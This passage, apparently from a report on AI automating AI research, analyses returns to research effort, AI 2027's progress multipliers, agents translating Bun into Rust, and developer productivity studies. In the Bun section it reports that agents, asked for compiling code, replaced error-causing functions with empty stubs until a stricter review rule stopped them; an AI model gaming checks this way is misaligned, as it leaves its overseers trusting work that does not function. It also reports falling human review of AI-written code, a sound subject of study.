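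Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic employees and academic researchers, assess the evidence for this. They estimate the size of the workforce by dividing the roughly ten trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 that a model used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. This gives about 20 million researchers, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert AI would cost no more to run than current models. It also counts a model's day of work on a task as equal to a researcher's, which would be wrong if the model often failed.

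They name four obstacles that could hold this workforce back. Research has diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers duplicate one another's work. It also needs computing power for experiments and data for models. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Finally, some processes take a long time however fast the researchers work. Training runs, for example, can last three months or more.

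The best-studied friction is diminishing returns. In the equation given earlier, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, and twice as good software provides twice as many effective researchers, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

where A is the quality of the software. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows down.

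Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the areas the 90% interval includes values well below 1. Some other published estimates are above 1 and others below. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

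### How soon progress could be ten times faster

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the central estimates were right. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality would therefore make progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling would take 76% as long. Progress would be ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, nine doublings would take about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

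The calculation begins when AI has fully automated AI research. It leaves out several of the frictions by assuming that r doesn't fall and that computing power and data don't run short.

The value of 1.40 for λ is surprisingly high, since forecasters usually assume values below 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than they constrain either one alone. If r stayed the same, the same calculation would give about two and a half years instead of one and a half with a λ of 0.7, and about four and a half years with a λ of 0.4. Progress would still accelerate in both cases, but the company and everyone else would have much longer to respond.

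Chan and colleagues also have doubts about r. Computing power grew along with research effort in the years they rely on, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more computing. In that case r would be lower once computing stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to count researchers by the names on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

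Long training runs could become a serious obstacle at this speed. If progress were ten times as fast, a three-month training run would span two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the model could be out of date before it was finished. Companies might avoid this by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding more efficient ways to train. Forethought earlier named fixed computing power and long training runs as the two main obstacles, and concluded that there were plausible ways around both. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much the workarounds for long training runs can help.

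### Why more researchers may not be enough

Another weakness of the equation is that it treats better researchers and more researchers as the same thing. Tadepalli points out that it implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all.

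A laboratory needs its AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets more automated researchers, but they wait for people to do the tasks AI can't. If only capability improves, the AI can do more kinds of work, but the same computing power has to cover all of them. Each kind of improvement has its own return to research effort, and both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

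Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so his result doesn't show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration.

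### AI 2027's progress multipliers

*AI 2027* describes the effect of automation with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve than they would with only human researchers. It puts the multiplier at 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for an AI that matches the best human researchers at all of AI research, 250 for one that is far better than they are, and 2,000 for a general superintelligence.

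The multiplier of 25 is close to Greenblatt's guess of 20 for AutomatedCorp, whose staff also match the best people. But the two figures aren't independent evidence, because Greenblatt took the number of copies and their speed from *AI 2027*, though he says his own estimates are similar, and Lifland worked on both forecasts.

These multipliers apply only to algorithms. If half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only 5.5 times as fast. Forecasters outside the project were more cautious in 2025. In a pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave 8%.

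The software developer Steve Newman has called *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law. The lowest multiplier, 5, is easy to reconcile with that law. If coding becomes a hundred times faster, research as a whole can become five times faster even if about 19% of the original work stays at ordinary speed. A multiplier of 250 is much harder to reconcile, because less than 0.4% of the work can stay at ordinary speed, or less than eight hours in a 2,000-hour working year. For a multiplier of 2,000, the limit is less than one hour.

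The forecasters considered this. In their scenario, hundreds of thousands of copies working about fifty times faster than people speed up algorithmic progress only about fifty times, because there isn't enough computing power for experiments. They also expect a superhuman researcher to need fewer experiments for each discovery, so the share of the work that isn't sped up would shrink as the AI improved. But that share would have to shrink to almost nothing to justify a multiplier of 250, and there is no evidence yet that better judgement can replace experiments to that extent.

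### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × increase in research effort per unit of capability × increase in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15%.

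Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

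Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from employees judging their own work. If productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold improvement each year. This would make the return to research about 2.1 and reduce the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The conclusion therefore depends on two numbers that outsiders can't measure well, and Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the data that would improve the estimates.

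Even if the feedback passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress could be very fast at first, but even if AI reduced the computing for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model.

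## What fast AI programmers have done so far

AI agents have finished a few large, well-defined programming jobs far sooner than a human team probably could have. People who use them for everyday work have sped up much less, often less than twofold. Both results bear on the estimate that the sped-up programmer gets 3 to 200 working years in each calendar year, but they measure different things.

### Translating Bun in eleven days

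Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript, two languages common on the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. The original was 535,496 lines long, not counting comments (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The job took 11 days, ending on 14 May, when the translation passed all of Bun's existing tests and Sumner merged it into the main version of the code.

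Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, so the agents were about 33 times as fast in calendar time. Three working years in 11 days is about 100 working years per calendar year, which is in the upper half of the estimated range. The project was also self-contained enough for the upper half, because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do and the tests made more than a million checks. Carlini's agents had a similar advantage when they built their C compiler.

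The year is Sumner's guess, though, and no human team did the same job for comparison. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. At Wheeler's average of about 3,750 lines per person-year, a program of this size would take 143 person-years, 48 times Sumner's figure. But Wheeler was estimating the work of writing new programs, and translating an existing one takes much less.

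The speed came mostly from using many agents. Up to 64 ran at once, in groups where one agent wrote code, two looked for faults in it and a fourth fixed them. If all 64 were running the whole time, they worked about 16,900 agent-hours on a job that Sumner thought would take people about 6,000 hours. Each agent would then have done about 21 minutes of human work per hour. Together they produced 690 million tokens, or about 11 a second each, well below the 50 a second that even older chips could produce. So the project is better evidence about a large, well-organised team than about one fast mind.

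Writing the code took only about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at that rate they could have written the whole program in seven hours. None of the new code worked yet when the translation was finished, and the agents then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and hundreds of failing test files. Even if they had translated the code instantly, the job would have taken about nine days.

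Sumner spent three hours planning the translation with Claude, tried the method on three files, and then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, they kept undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, they replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He stopped this by giving the reviewing agents a stricter rule. The agents might have lost days to either problem if nobody had been watching.

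Most of the evidence about the translation's quality also comes from Sumner. He reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards, and says his team has fixed them all. He also says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one and runs 2% to 5% faster. Willison found independent evidence that people are using the new version. His own copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, contained the names of 563 Rust files.

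Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, 34 days after the merge. If a human translation had also needed 34 days before anyone relied on it, agents would have made the whole job about 9 times as fast, instead of 33 times. As Willison noted, Bun's other users could still get the new version only as a test release on 19 July.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

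The 52 measures how much faster the code became, not how much faster Claude worked than the researcher. Calculating Claude's speed would require knowing how long it took to match the researcher's fourfold improvement, but Anthropic gives only the researcher's time. Claude was four to eight times as fast as the researcher if it took an hour, and no faster if it took eight hours.

It is also hard to say how long a person would need to make the code 52 times faster. A 4-fold speedup takes two doublings, and a 52-fold speedup takes about 5.7. If every doubling took as long as each of the first two, a person would need 11 to 23 hours. Later doublings are probably harder, so a person might need far longer or never get there, in which case the result reflects the quality of Claude's work more than how fast Claude works.

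Anthropic warns that the size of the improvement depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect a similar gain when training real models. Comparing the two Claude models is more informative because they worked on the same task.

Anthropic gives one example that includes timings. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. Counting eight-hour working days, that is roughly 8 to 12 times as fast, though Anthropic chose the example and estimated the human time itself.

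### Gains in everyday work

The best-known controlled study of AI programming tools found that they slowed developers down. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI tools from February to June 2025, so developers worked at about 0.84 times their speed without AI.

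METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, which are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. Neither is clearly different from no effect. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger effects in the same data. Even the developer who seemed to gain most was about 25% faster.

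METR considers the results weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, so the study missed cases where the tools might have made someone ten times faster. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made their times hard to record.

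*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and more recent tools. It followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues can review before adding them to a program. By the end of the study, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

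Some of that increase would have happened anyway or had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer with others at the company in the same month, and their main estimate is 1.46 times. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the count doesn't measure how useful the extra changes were.

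*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several stages of software production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

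| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The speed-up measured in lines of code is 13 times as large as the speed-up measured in releases. Each release may now contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss. But Demirer and colleagues also found that total use of newly launched apps hadn't risen in any of four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. There were more new apps, and a larger share of them had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

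Companies reporting on their own automation often use measures from the top of that table. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not have needed one. Both the speed and value estimates may be too high, because the developers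 in METR's first trial overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points.

Epoch AI similarly warns that the time people would have needed to reproduce AI-assisted work is an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI they would have built less or something different. Sumner, for example, says his team would never have spent a year on the Bun translation, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time.

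### Research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had spent months on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for experiments, and had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

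The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper's conclusions, for example, didn't follow from its evidence. Comparing six days with several months doesn't give a speed-up factor, because neither agent finished the job.

More time would probably not have helped much. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times and found many of the faults that human reviewers later noticed. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to weak findings, but they needed to change the research itself. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

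Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, another member of the team, had previously argued that AI is a normal technology. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews, so others can judge whether the rejections were fair.

Anthropic reports a much better result on a research problem with a numerical score. The problem was how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, and a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between a poor result and the best possible one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Two people work about 80 hours in a week, so the agents took ten times as many hours and achieved about four times as much. The method didn't transfer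 cleanly to full-sized models, and people chose the problem and the scoring.

The agents in both studies could write code and run experiments. Anthropic's agents could also check after each attempt whether they were getting closer, while the other study's agents had to judge for themselves what counted as a good answer.

### Why whole projects speed up less than single tasks

The gap between the large speed-ups on some tasks and the small gains in ordinary work has four common explanations, which make different predictions.

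| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Waiting for machines | Faster computers and tests raise output more than better models do |
| Review by people | Finished code piles up, and output rises if a company adds reviewers or drops reviews |
| Missing abilities | Gains are largest where tests define success, and more time or more reviewers help little elsewhere |
| Slow adoption | Heavy users gain much more than others, and gains grow as people get used to the same tools |

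**Waiting for machines.** Computers sometimes held up the Bun translation. Sumner had forgotten to raise the disk speed on the computer he rented, so one slow search could freeze every agent's work for minutes. In ordinary offices, a developer can do something else while an agent runs, so waiting for machines probably explains only a small part of the gap.

**Human review.** At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. Anthropic also says human code review has become a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human work at the next. With that elasticity and equal weights, the formula used earlier for research laboratories implies that unlimited AI output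 would raise the result of a stage by at most 26%.

But companies can reduce human review, and He and colleagues found that this one did. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, although that measure would miss damage that takes longer to appear. Output still only about doubled, so review was not the only limit.

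The same shift may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to have had a human review. The difference disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it.

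**Missing abilities** are the explanation that best fits the research results, because the agents failed with time and money to spare. This explanation also fits a pattern at the company, where adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. Old programs often depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, and the developers METR first studied also worked on mature projects. However, the company's newer code uses more modern languages, which could account for some of the difference.

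Anthropic tested judgement more directly by taking 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asking Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions to the researcher's choices 64% of the time. In separate cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These figures are weak evidence because Claude was judging Claude's suggestions, but they suggest that models still fall short of people at their best.

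Adoption clearly matters across a whole country. *Who is using AI to code?* estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' output by 3.6%. A study by He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and reached about twice its earlier level after nine months. Models were improving over the same months, so practice may explain only part of the gain. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests at the company studied, which left little room for wider use. Slow adoption also can't explain the fall from 17.3 to 1.3 in the GitHub figures, because those figures compare people who had already adopted the tools.

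Another reason for the gap is that people who use AI still do much of their own thinking at ordinary speed. In the Microsoft survey described earlier, developers spent only about a fifth of their week coding new features and debugging, so they would be only 1.25 times as fast even if AI did both instantly. By Amdahl's formula, the company's gain of 1.46 times would similarly imply that about 68% of the original work still ran at ordinary speed, if AI did the rest instantly.

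That is far above the unaccelerated share of 10% to 30% for the sped-up programmer, who would also plan, read and make decisions a hundred times faster. The workplace studies therefore measure ordinary programmers with fast assistants, and the small gains they found don't show that the estimate for a fast programmer is too high. The Bun translation is closer to the thought experiment, because agents also did most of the reviewing and debugging, but the old program already determined nearly everything about what to build.
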